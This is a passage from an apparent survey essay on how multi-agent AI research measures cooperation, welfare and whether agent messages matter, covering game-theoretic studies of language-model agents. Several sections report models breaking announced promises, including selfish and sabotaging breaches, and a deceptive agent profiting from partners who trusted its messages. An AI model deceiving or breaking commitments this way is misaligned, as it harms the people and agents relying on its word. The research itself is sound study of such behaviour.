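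With messages, the agents chose A, the label for the mutually beneficial action in every game, 82% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 84% in Snowdrift, 89% in the Stag Hunt and 90% in Harmony. These rates are surprisingly close given how much the games' incentives differ. Choosing A in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be sensible when the game repeats and nobody knows when it will end, but the agents may also have formed a habit of choosing A. Because the label never changed, we can't tell strategy from habit using the totals alone. Lorè and colleagues avoid giving A a single strategic meaning across the games, and they treat persistence as separate from cooperation.

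### Wanting the right thing and being able to do it

Sourbut and colleagues break total welfare down into parts. In their model, each person (a principal) delegates decisions to one machine agent, and the agents then play a game. They define four measures, each between 0 and 1. To compare rewards on different scales, they first subtract an agent's average reward over all outcomes from each of its rewards, then divide by the size of what is left, $m_i$. Here $\nu(u_i)$ denotes agent $i$'s rewards after this step, $\nu(\hat u_i)$ denotes its principal's, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ denotes the distance measure.

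- Individual alignment is $1 - \tfrac12 \lVert \nu(\hat u_i) - \nu(u_i) \rVert$. It is 1 if the agent and its principal have identical preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones.
- Individual capability is how far the agent gets from its worst possible response towards its best, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment is $1 - \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j} \lVert \mu - \nu(u_i) \rVert$, where $\mu$ represents the preferences of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total.
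- Collective capability is the largest $\delta$ for which the agents' welfare reaches $w_\epsilon + \delta\,(w_\star - w_0)$. Here $w_\star$ is the maximum welfare, $w_0$ is the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium, and $w_\epsilon$ is the worst welfare that agents with these individual capabilities could settle into.

In Sourbut and colleagues' car-route example, the maximum average welfare is 4, when one car takes each road, and the ideal is 6. With the distance measure from their experiments, the cars' collective alignment is about 0.35.

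Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so two cars that are individually capable but can't cooperate both take it and average 3. Their collective capability is 0. It is 1 if they reliably split up, and 0.5 if they average 3.5.

A pair can also average 3 by splitting up on three days out of four and, on the fourth, both going to the seafront by mistake and earning nothing. These cars often cooperate, but they earn the same average as the pair that never does. If the passengers had actually preferred the seafront, two cars could coordinate perfectly on their own rewards and still serve their passengers badly.

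Sourbut and colleagues prove that any one of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed. They also bound how far the principals' welfare $\hat w$ can fall below its maximum. If every agent's rewards are on the same scale relative to its principal's, the bound is

$$\hat w_\star - \hat w \;\le\; \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i\,(1-\mathrm{IA}_i) \;+\; r\Big[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star - w_0)\Big]$$

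where $n$ is the number of agents, $\hat m_i$ is the size of principal $i$'s rewards, $r$ is the common ratio of scales and $K$ is a constant that depends on the distance measure. The sum over individual alignment ($\mathrm{IA}_i$) covers losses from agents that want the wrong thing. Inside the brackets, $w_0 - w_\epsilon$ covers individual mistakes, and the term with collective capability ($\mathrm{CC}$) covers failures to cooperate. Collective alignment limits the remaining gap, between the maximum and the ideal.

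Alignment depends on the payoffs, and capability depends on how the agents play. Cheap talk doesn't change the payoffs, so any gain it brings must come through individual or collective capability. In Harmony, the only equilibrium is also the best outcome, so collective capability can add nothing. The whole gain there comes from individual capability, because messages led the agents to do what was already in their own interest.

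The Prisoner's Dilemma results are harder to interpret. The silent pairs' total of 4.67 was barely better than the 4.5 that two agents flipping coins would average in any of the four games, which all use the same four payoffs. Because the equilibrium total in the Prisoner's Dilemma is only 2, the coin-flippers have a collective capability of 0.63 by the definition above. Sourbut and colleagues deliberately ignore how agents reach their welfare, whether through promises, norms or anything else, so random play can score as cooperation on the measure.

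Capability is also hard to estimate from observation. An observer has to compare what the agents did with alternatives that may never have occurred, and watching agents only in a group doesn't show how well each would do alone. In Sourbut and colleagues' tests on random games, alignment was far easier to infer than capability.

### Copies of one model and mixed populations

Many experiments use self-play, in which copies of the same model interact. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether good results in self-play survive when users can switch to whatever earns more. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three 20-round games and then turn them into code. Half the prompts asked for a "Collective" attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a "Selfish"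 one. The models produced 9,216 strategies. The agents could not communicate, and each saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round.

In self-play, the models differed widely. In the public goods game, where a contribution costs 1 and returns 2 to the group, Gemini's strategies earned good totals even in all-Selfish groups. Welfare for Claude and GPT collapsed once the share of Collective strategies fell to around 40%, and GPT groups with a Selfish majority came close to the lowest possible total. But in the game where agents harvest a shared resource, a group of 64 Collective Gemini strategies reached only half the available welfare, while Claude's and GPT's Collective strategies did well.

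The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. In the table, welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible total to 100% for the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4: welfare | Collective share | Groups of 64: welfare | Collective share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

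Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups protect cooperation because some of them consist entirely of Collective agents and do very well. The incentive to contribute is also weaker in larger groups. An agent that contributes 1 unit to the public good gets back $2/n$ in a group of $n$ agents, so its net loss is 0.5 in a group of 4 and about 0.97 in a group of 64. When the researchers varied the strength of imitation, the exact figures changed, but larger groups still had the greater risk of a bad outcome.

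Selection can also favour cooperation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four social dilemmas, instructed to maximise their own points. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.07 in one-shot games, and simulated selection lowered this to 0.02. When the same partners met repeatedly, the average was 0.59, and selection raised it to 0.99. With contracts that let players pay each other for particular actions, it rose from 0.80 to nearly 1. Cooperation was much weaker when partners changed every round, even though the models could look up their partners' records (0.32, or 0.23 with longer chains of records). So the same models can look cooperative or uncooperative depending on what the rules reward.

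### Contributions that ignore the stakes

An agent that always does its share and an agent that weighs the situation can earn identical totals. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, separated the two by varying the stakes. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, then with probability $p$ a catastrophe destroys everything they have kept. If $X$ is the total contributed, the group's expected welfare is

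$$W = \begin{cases} 240 - X & \text{if } X \ge 120 \\ (1-p)(240 - X) & \text{if } X < 120 \end{cases}$$

When the risk is 90%, the group earns 120 by contributing exactly 120, but only 24 by contributing nothing. When the risk is 10%, contributing nothing earns 216, so a group that contributes 120 earns 96 less than it could. Contributing 120 is the better policy only when the risk is above 50%.

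The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models. This table covers self-play at eleven risk levels from 0 to 100%, where the best possible payoff averages 25.5 per player.

| Model | Contribution per player at zero risk | Games reaching the target | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
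| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Gemini's players contributed 2 in almost every round at every risk level. At 90% risk, they earn the maximum, as would a group that weighed the risk perfectly, so the two can be told apart only in the low-risk games. Except for Grok, which gave far more, the models contributed about an equal share of the target at every positive risk level. Strong risk aversion could explain that pattern, but not the contributions at zero risk, which could not help anyone.

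The prompt partly explains those contributions, because it stated that the group "must" reach the target and did not state the players' own goal. Neutral wording changed little, but adding that only the player's own cash mattered cut Claude's zero-risk contribution from 18.0 to 0.3 and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. Both still paid a full share at 10% risk. With this addition, only GPT-5.6 Luna responded clearly to the size of the risk, contributing 7.7 at 10% and 20.1 at 90%. When asked separately under the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified which strategy paid more at each risk level, but their contributions stayed about the same.

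Qwen usually contributed 2 per round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of six Gemini copies always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini copies and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude or Grok could still reach it with a Qwen player because they contributed more than needed. A high total in self-play is therefore weak evidence of how well a model copes with a less reliable partner.

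Huynh and colleagues also simulated imitation among the five models. Within a group, the player that contributes least always earns most unless the catastrophe is certain, since everyone faces the same outcome. When the whole population was one group of six, imitation favoured Qwen, and at 90% risk groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if models were picked at random. With 30 agents mixing across groups of six, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. This is compatible with Willis and colleagues' finding about large groups, because they enlarged the groups themselves, while Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population and kept groups at six.

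### Promises that agents break

Neither of these two experiments on groups let the agents talk. Where agents do talk, one natural measure of conduct is whether they do what they said they would. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-shot games with three to five players. Each model learned what it and the other players had publicly announced, then chose its real action in private. The models acted against their announcements in 56.6% of cases. The researchers sorted these breaches by their effect, assuming that everyone else kept their word:

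| Type of breach | Agent's own payoff | Group's welfare | How often models did it when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Does not fall | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Rises | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | Does not rise | 19.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B both broke 56.6% of their promises, but selfish breaches made up about 14% of all Claude's decisions and 22% of Qwen's. According to another model's ratings, most of the explanations given for breaches showed little sign that the model giving them had noticed it was breaking a promise.

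The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models hadn't chosen to make these promises. The models also had instructions to maximise their own payout. Shi and colleagues expect that models would also break promises they chose to make. Their experiment doesn't test this, but it is plausible given the broken commitments in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*.

A breach that looks harmless on its own may do harm if others reason the same way. In one of the games, all players lose 5 if nobody volunteers. If somebody does, each volunteer earns 0 and everyone else earns 1. Suppose two of three players have announced that they will volunteer. If one backs out, the total payoff rises from 1 to 2, a win-win breach. If both back out, each relying on the other, the total falls to −15.

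### Which acts count as cooperative

Measuring cooperative conduct requires deciding which acts are cooperative. This is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the answer can change within a single game. In Willis and colleagues' collective-risk game, each player that doesn't contribute keeps 1, and everyone gets a further 2 if at least half contribute. A group of 64 earns 160 per round if exactly 32 contribute and only 128 if all 64 do, so a 33rd contributor makes a sacrifice that lowers the total. In Huynh and colleagues' game, contributing helps the group when the risk is high and hurts it when the risk is low.

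Cooperation is even harder to judge from behaviour in richer tasks. In the Harvest runs that Jaques and colleagues discarded, one agent left more apples for everyone else because it never learned to collect them, which looked like restraint. In Welfare Diplomacy, a player that keeps an army could be either hostile or sensibly cautious about the attacker.

The usual way to settle such cases is to check whether an act helps the group, which again requires a measure of welfare. Shi and colleagues had to choose one for each game. In their fishing game, welfare is 1 if the total catch stays within a limit and the lake survives, and 0 if the lake collapses. An agent that announced a catch of 3 but took only 2, when the lake was safe anyway, counts as sabotaging, because it lost a fish without changing whether the lake survived. If welfare were the number of fish left in the lake, the same act would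 be altruistic. The researchers acknowledge that other definitions could put some breaches in different categories.

An overall conduct score also depends on how much weight each situation gets. Willis and colleagues tested every strategy on all 5,461 histories possible in a four-player game of seven rounds. Three quarters of those histories lead into the final round, where cooperation is least likely to be reciprocated. In the public goods game, Gemini's Selfish strategies cooperated about as rarely as the others on this test, although they cooperated far more in every round except the last.

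A more basic objection is that outcomes are what affect people. A passenger stuck in traffic gains nothing from learning that both cars had cooperative dispositions, and a fishing village needs the lake to survive whatever the motives of those who fish it. This seems right about why cooperation matters. But an operator deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to predict outcomes with partners and stakes the agent hasn't yet encountered, and total welfare in self-play is poor evidence for that.

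Some tests of how agents behave avoid most of the problems with labels. Huynh and colleagues counted what agents paid after the pool had reached its target or could no longer reach it. When five scripted partners contributed nothing, Qwen paid another 12.1 units per game after the target was out of reach, and Grok paid 11.1, while the other three models almost stopped. The prompt didn't display the running total, so some of these payments may be due to arithmetic errors. Whatever their cause, they can be called waste without a theory of cooperation. Those who judge cooperation by group welfare can also accept the test, because each unit paid at that point lowers the group's expected total unless the catastrophe is certain.

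## Whether the messages caused the gain

Group welfare can rise when a channel opens even if the agents get nothing useful from the messages. A channel adds weights to each network or extra text to each prompt, and experimenters may spend more time tuning the version that has it. $\Delta W$ includes the effects of these differences, so experimenters have to change only the content of the messages to find out how much of the gain comes from it.

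### Rival causes and their controls

| Rival cause | How it can raise $W$ | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Extra capacity | Agents have more weights, or more text to compute with | Keep the channel, but fill it with noise during training |
| Easier optimisation | Learning to produce messages also improves how the network represents the task | Train agents to produce messages, but don't deliver them |
| More tuning | The best of many runs beats the best of a few | Try equally many settings with and without the channel, then rerun the winners with new random seeds |
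| Random tie-breaking | Agents use random symbols to choose between equally good plans | Supply random symbols from outside |
| Learned conventions | Agents settle on a fixed pattern of play and stop needing messages | Replace the messages after training, and train silent agents for longer |

Easier optimisation is also a concern in practice. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), some agents learned to describe what they saw in language but never communicated, and they still did better than agents without the language training.

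Unequal tuning can make a useless channel appear to raise scores. Suppose scores across settings follow the same normal distribution with and without the channel. On average, the best of 100 settings will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10 about 1.5. An experimenter who tries 100 settings with the channel and 10 without it should therefore expect an apparent gain of about one standard deviation.

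Random tie-breaking is a borderline case. The messages do cause the gain, because identical agents earn more when they exchange random bits to settle on different actions. But they would earn just as much if the experimenter generated the bits and showed them to both agents, so the gain isn't evidence that the messages carried information about the world.

### Signalling without listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to separate communication from its side effects. At the time, most researchers added a channel, reported that reward went up, and inspected the messages by eye. Lowe and colleagues distinguished positive signalling from positive listening, the two properties that Eccles and colleagues later encouraged in training. An agent counts as listening if it behaves differently after some message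 than after a blank one. Lowe and colleagues found that most existing measures captured only signalling.

One such measure is speaker consistency:

$$\mathrm{SC} = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\ln\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

Here $m$ is the symbol an agent sends and $a$ is the action it then takes, with probabilities estimated from counts over many games. SC is the mutual information between the two, or how much the symbol reduces an observer's uncertainty about the action. SC is 0 if the symbol and action are unrelated. If the agent takes two actions equally often and the action can always be predicted from the symbol, SC is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

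Lowe and colleagues tested the measure on pairs of small networks that played one-round games with a payoff table for each agent. Both agents saw both tables. One agent sent a symbol, the other replied with a symbol, and then both acted at once. The games had 2, 4 or 8 actions per agent, with 4, 6 or 10 symbols respectively. The agents' interests partly conflicted, and each learned from its own reward.

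The researchers first kept the payoffs the same in every round, and the agents did not learn to communicate in any game they tried. SC was zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both agents defected, and in Battle of the Sexes, where two agents want to go to the same event but prefer different ones. In Battle of the Sexes, a pair earns 3 in total for meeting and nothing otherwise. One agent's reward averaged 1.5 over ten runs, with exactly the spread that would result if five runs had settled on each event. If so, those pairs would have earned the maximum total by following a convention, without communicating.

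The researchers then drew new random payoffs for every round, so that each agent would be less certain what the other was about to do. SC now rose well above its value for random messages, and in plots of the policies one agent clearly seemed to be announcing its next action. To check whether this mattered, they trained other pairs with the messages scrambled: whatever symbol an agent sent, the other received a random one. These are the results for two actions per agent:

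| Training | Speaker consistency | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 1.43 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.198 | 1.42 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 1.39 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 1.41 |

The agents signalled just as consistently when scrambling prevented anyone from receiving their messages, and the rewards were the same to within the margin of error, about 0.08. Results were similar in larger games. With four actions, the mean reward was 1.63 normally and 1.60 with scrambling. With eight, it was 1.12 normally and 1.13 with scrambling.

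The signalling was a by-product of the networks' design, in which each agent used the same hidden layers to choose its action and its symbol. To act well, the network had to learn to separate situations that required different actions. Any symbol computed from those layers would then partly reflect the coming action, even if the weights that produced the symbol were random. This explains why SC stayed high when the message output got no training and almost vanished when messages had a network of their own.

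The agents also had little reason to listen. Lowe and colleagues trained additional networks to predict an agent's action and found that the networks did about as well without its message, because the payoff tables already contained the same information. The experiment therefore shows that signalling can arise by accident, but not that independent learners can't communicate. Eccles and colleagues' digit game is a much better test of whether they can, because the listener needed the message.

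Language models also produce messages and actions with the same network, so they should show some speaker consistency whether or not anybody reads the messages. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, measured this consistency for copies of Gemma 3 12B in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Messages contained 0.50 bits of information about the sender's next action when agents were prompted to be benevolent, 0.49 when they were prompted to be neutral, and 0.02 when they were prompted to deceive.

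Agents can act on a sender's messages even when consistency is low. In a four-player game about cleaning and harvesting, one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them. The others probably acted on its messages, even though a deceiver's messages in the Prisoner's Dilemma had revealed almost nothing about its next action.

### Measuring the influence of a message

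To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication, or CIC. The experimenter pauses a game before the listener acts, feeds it each possible symbol in turn, and records how its action probabilities change. For a single game,

$$\mathrm{CIC} = \sum_{m} p(m) \sum_{a} p(a \mid m)\,\ln\frac{p(a \mid m)}{p(a)}, \qquad p(a) = \sum_m p(m)\,p(a \mid m)$$

where $a$ is now the listener's action and $p(m)$ is the probability that the sender would have sent $m$. The result is then averaged over many games.

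Suppose a sender uses two symbols equally often, and a listener goes left 90% of the time after the first and 10% of the time after the second. Overall it goes left half the time. Each symbol contributes equally, so

$$\mathrm{CIC} = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

A listener that ignored the symbols would have the same probabilities after either one, so every logarithm would be $\ln 1$ and CIC would be 0. A listener that always obeyed them would have a CIC of 0.693.

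The calculation has to be done within each game. An earlier measure, instantaneous coordination, pools messages and responses over all games, so it can miss perfect listening. This happens when one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other always gives the best response. The best response to "I will play 1" depends on the payoffs, and over many random payoff tables it is action 1 about half the time, so the pooled data show no relationship between message and response.

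The CIC values that Lowe and colleagues report are probably too high. They give the minimum as 1.386 for the smallest games, 1.792 for the middle size and 2.303 for the largest, but by their own algorithm a listener that ignores all messages scores 0. These minimums are $\ln 4$, $\ln 6$ and $\ln 10$, the logarithms of the numbers of symbols. The most likely explanation is a programming error. If the program averaged over the $M$ symbols to get $p(a)$, where the formula sums over them, $p(a)$ would be too small by a factor of $M$, and every result would be too high by exactly $\ln M$.

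The offset doesn't affect the main conclusion, but it changes how the numbers should be read. In the smallest games the reported average was 1.408, so the actual influence was about 0.022 nats, or 3% of the maximum possible with two actions. For the larger sizes, the actual influence was 0.005 and 0.000 nats.

Lowe and colleagues also report that 89.3% of the smallest games were within 2% of the minimum. Two per cent of 1.386 is 0.028 nats, which still allows a little influence. A listener that chose an action 40% of the time after half of the symbols and 60% after the rest would fall within that margin. If the remaining 10.7% of games accounted for all of the influence, they would average about 0.2 nats each, which is a fair amount. So some agents may have listened in a minority of games, though listening didn't noticeably raise their rewards.

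CIC has limits even when it is computed correctly. It weights symbols by how often the sender uses them, so a sender that always repeats one symbol scores 0, however strongly the listener would react to another. It also measures influence only on the listener's next action. It doesn't show that the influence helped anyone, since a listener can be influenced in ways that harm it.

CIC is also weaker evidence if the agents were trained to increase it. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) rewards one agent for influencing another's policy, as Jaques and colleagues did earlier, and reports that removing this objective hurt final performance in some tasks. That is a reason to train on influence, but a high CIC afterwards mostly shows that the training worked. The experimenter needs another measure to show that the messages were useful.

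Eccles and colleagues ran a more concrete test of listening in Treasure Hunt. After 100 steps, they replaced all of the first agent's messages in a trained pair with the symbol that most strongly indicated one particular tunnel. The agent that collects treasure then reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when the messages were left alone. In their best pair, the time fell from 85 steps to 41. The collector's behaviour changed as the symbol's usual meaning predicts, which is stronger evidence of listening than just any change would be.

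### Is a rise in reward sufficient?

Lowe and colleagues concluded that a higher reward with a channel is sufficient evidence of communication and should always be measured. They added that communication can occur without this gain, because agents without a channel may do just as well through a learned convention. They also considered the gain weak evidence for comparing two algorithms, because the one that earns more may choose better actions rather than communicate better.

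The second and third parts of this verdict hold up well, but the first seems too strong. They argued that if a channel raises reward, the agents must be using it to transmit information that affects their behaviour. Their summary marks which claims rest on an experiment or a counterexample, and this one is unmarked. Their experiments couldn't have tested it, because the channel produced no gain.

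Any of the rival causes could raise reward without the messages being responsible. The agents in the language-training study gained without exchanging messages, and uneven tuning can create a difference between two identical set-ups. A rise in reward therefore shows that the messages caused the gain only if the experimenter has ruled out the rival causes, or if the total is above the independent ceiling, which no silent agents can exceed. Given enough runs and equal tuning, a rise does show that adding the channel caused the gain in some way, which may be enough for the warehouse operator.

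### Four kinds of silence

Much of the disagreement about whether messages matter comes from the choice of baseline. Experimenters use at least four.

Training a second group without a channel shows how much the channel changes group welfare as part of the design. Lowe and colleagues recommend this for comparing algorithms. The silent agents can find other ways to coordinate, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the messages from the effects of capacity and easier optimisation.

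Silencing trained agents is much cheaper. The experimenter sets all messages to zero and measures how far the reward falls. The trouble is that the network may never have seen a blank message during training, and unfamiliar inputs can make networks fail even if the messages contained nothing useful. (The same objection applies to Lowe and colleagues' definition of listening, which also uses a blank message for comparison. CIC avoids it by comparing symbols that the sender actually uses.)

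In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), replacing the messages with zeros lowered the success rate from 89.4% to 88.6% when agents could see the whole grid, and from 31.89% to 30.26% when they couldn't. Both drops are so small that unfamiliar input alone could explain them, and they suggest that the agents hardly depended on the messages. The paper nevertheless treats the first drop as evidence of a causal link.

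Scrambling replaces each message with a random one or with a message from another agent or episode. Messages from other episodes are the better choice because they resemble what the listener is used to. After scrambling, the sender and listener no longer see the same symbol. A fall in reward could therefore mean that the agents had been using the messages as a shared source of randomness. The experimenter can check this by showing the replacement to the sender as well.

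The fourth option, a constant message, carries no information but is still familiar if the agents often use that symbol. It can also mislead the agent that receives it. In Treasure Hunt, a constant symbol for the wrong tunnel would repeatedly send the collector there, and the pair could do worse than if the collector had searched alone.

Using more than one baseline makes a result more convincing. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a significant drop in performance both when messages were random and when they were zero. The paper describes the value of communication in this field as still under debate.

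*Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) studies teams that exchange their intended moves while finding paths around one another. Shuffling the messages between agents sharply reduced performance in large teams. Repeating only each agent's initial message was about as harmful as removing the intentions, so the agents needed up-to-date content. The paper also points out that such tests show what a trained policy relies on, not how well a team would do if it had trained without those messages.

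That distinction accounts for many apparent contradictions. Agents can do much worse when silenced after training, even if agents that trained in silence do just as well as the first group did with messages. In the same way, a person who always uses a navigation app will get lost if it fails, even though they might have learned the streets without it.

### Splitting a gain in two

Several studies from 2026 combine these baselines to divide a gain into parts. They concern language models that pass each other internal vectors instead of text, which researchers can't easily read, so the only way to find out what a message contributes is to replace it. The tasks are exam questions with a shared goal, but the arithmetic works equally well for group welfare:

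$$W_{\text{right}} - W_{\text{none}} = \underbrace{(W_{\text{other}} - W_{\text{none}})}_{\text{any message}} + \underbrace{(W_{\text{right}} - W_{\text{other}})}_{\text{right content}}$$

$W_{\text{other}}$ is the score when the listener gets a genuine message that the sender wrote for a different question.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) used this split for two sizes of the model Qwen3. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) made similar comparisons on science questions, where each of two agents had one of the two facts needed for the answer. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested models on medical questions, using a zeroed message instead of no message. The table gives the effects in percentage points of accuracy.

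| Study and task | Any message | Right content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Emu: competition maths, smaller model | +8.3 | +6.7 | +15.0 |
| Zhang and Emu: competition maths, larger model | +8.1 | +1.9 | +10.0 |
| Zhang and Emu: school maths, smaller model | −6.2 | +5.2 | −1.0 |
| Gazzaev and colleagues: science, facts split between agents | −25.8 | +34.0 | +8.2 |
| Cheng and colleagues: medicine | +14.3 | +0.4 | +14.7 |

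In the medical test, an experimenter who only zeroed the messages would have credited them with a gain of nearly 15 points, but the listener could get almost all of that gain from a message about a different question. In the school maths test, the total effect of the messages was close to zero, although the right content helped. The competition maths results come from only 60 and 40 questions, so those splits are rough, and the content effect for the larger model could be zero.

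The science result shows that the content effect can be much larger than the value of the channel. The listener answered 72.6% of questions correctly with no message, 80.8% with the right one and 46.8% with the wrong one. It had learned to rely on its messages, so a wrong one lowered its accuracy by 25.8 points compared with no message. The 34-point difference between right and wrong messages is strong evidence that the listener used the content, but having the channel raised accuracy by only 8.2 points.

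Cheng and colleagues also tested cases in which the listener couldn't answer alone. They gave the sender newly generated facts that no model could have seen in training and asked the listener a question with four possible answers. Accuracy was 100% with the right message and 23 to 25% with a message of irrelevant facts, about what guessing would give. On standard maths and science tests, which the listener could often solve alone, accuracy with a mismatched message was usually within 2.8 points of accuracy with the right one.

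Zhang and Emu added a control that matters for language models in general. They let the listener write a message to itself, using as much computation as the sender had. On school maths, the smaller model scored 2 points higher with its own message than with the sender's, though the difference was within the margin of error. In such a case, the gain attributed to communication might not require a second agent.

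### Dummy text in a mixed-motive game

Lorè and colleagues came closest to this kind of test with mixed motives. They took the records of games that had included messages and asked each model again for its next move, changing only the current message. They measured how likely the model was to switch actions between rounds, so the results do not directly show how much of the gain in $W$ the messages caused. The table shows how far each text reduced the switching rate, in percentage points, compared with no message. A negative number means more switching.

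| Text shown to the model | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Model's own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Unrelated dummy text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Dummy text, labelled as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

For Falcon, irrelevant text worked as well as a real message. For Qwen, irrelevant text produced more than half of the effect of a real message, and Qwen's own words, presented as its partner's, worked as well as the partner's real message. For Granite, the current message made almost no difference, but the channel cut switching by 73.5 points over whole games. That effect must have built up in some other way, perhaps through earlier messages or because writing a message made Granite more consistent.

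The measured effect of message content depends heavily on the choice of dummy text. For Qwen, a real message beats plain dummy text by about 5.5 points, but it beats dummy text labelled with the partner's name by 21. Irrelevant text with that label may confuse a model, so the larger figure probably includes the effect of that confusion.

The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment of Tirapongprasert and colleagues gives better reason to think that the messages' content mattered. Chance reversed one action in ten, so a partner's defection could be an accident. Neutral agents returned to cooperation after mutual defection 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. An agent that can explain a defection or announce its next move gives its partner a reason to cooperate again.

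But the researchers didn't scramble the messages, and the prompt in their silent condition also told the agents that they could not communicate with their opponent in any way. This sentence might make a model more suspicious, which would lower the baseline. Experimenters can avoid the problem by leaving the sentence out, or by keeping the channel open and delivering messages from other games.

### Coordinating without talking

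A silent baseline also depends on how well the agents can guess each other's choices. Two people who must name the same number between 1 and 100 without talking often succeed by choosing 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such conspicuous choices focal points. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 language models on such tasks, using questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

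The models often matched each other's answers at least as well as people did. They did clearly worse than people on the Nottingham questions when told to coordinate, apparently because the best answers depended on cultural associations, while the models preferred options in the middle. Prompting them to choose the most culturally relevant option closed the gap. More reasoning didn't help, and sometimes ended in an arbitrary rule such as taking the first option on the list. Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups.

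Aharon and colleagues also used a mixed-motive game. Two players sit at different places on a board and assign each of several disks to one player or the other, simultaneously and without messages. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value. Each player wants more disks, but both lose a fifth of a disk's value if they disagree about who gets it.

The researchers paired two sizes of the model GPT-oss with choices that people had made in an earlier experiment. With the smaller model, the person averaged 18.8 points and the model 28.5, for a total of 47.3. With the larger one, they averaged 32.0 and 28.5, for a total of 60.6. So the better model raised the total by 13 points without any messages, and nearly all of the gain went to the human partner. A message channel that added 13 points to the smaller model's total might add much less to the larger one's.

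This board gives silent players a cue for dividing the disks, since each disk can go to whoever is closest. The negotiation in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* has no such cue, and two copies of one model can easily order the same thing. Their tendency to choose alike raises the silent baseline when agents need to match but can lower it when they need to differ, and the apparent value of talk changes with that baseline.

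## Whether more communication should raise welfare at all

Even in a carefully controlled comparison, adding a channel may leave the group's total welfare unchanged or lower it. This could happen because the agents failed to communicate, or because the group was made worse off by accurate information that every agent received and understood. A fall in total welfare therefore doesn't show that communication failed.

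### Why one agent can't lose and several can

Suppose a lone agent picks an action $a$ without knowing the state of the world $s$, and earns $u(a,s)$. If it first receives a free message $m$ about the state, then

$$\mathbb{E}_m\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid m]\Big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

An agent that chooses the best action for each message can't expect to do worse than it would without the message, because it could always take the action it would have chosen without it. Communication can't lower the pooled ceiling either, because a planner can also ignore anything it is told.

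The argument fails when other agents respond to what one agent knows. In the game of Chicken described earlier, two drivers who choose at the same moment each have an expected payoff of 4.67 in the mixed equilibrium, where both randomize. If the second driver instead sees the first one's choice before making its own, and the first driver knows this, the first goes straight because the second will then swerve. The second driver's payoff drops to 2, and the total drops from 9.33 to 9. If the second driver could look without the first one knowing, its expected payoff would rise to 5.33, so the harm comes from the first driver's response to being observed.

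Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, proved that in almost every game, some small change that gives a player more information would leave that player worse off. The result assumes that the possible changes are unrestricted. *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) notes that in games even private information can have negative value.

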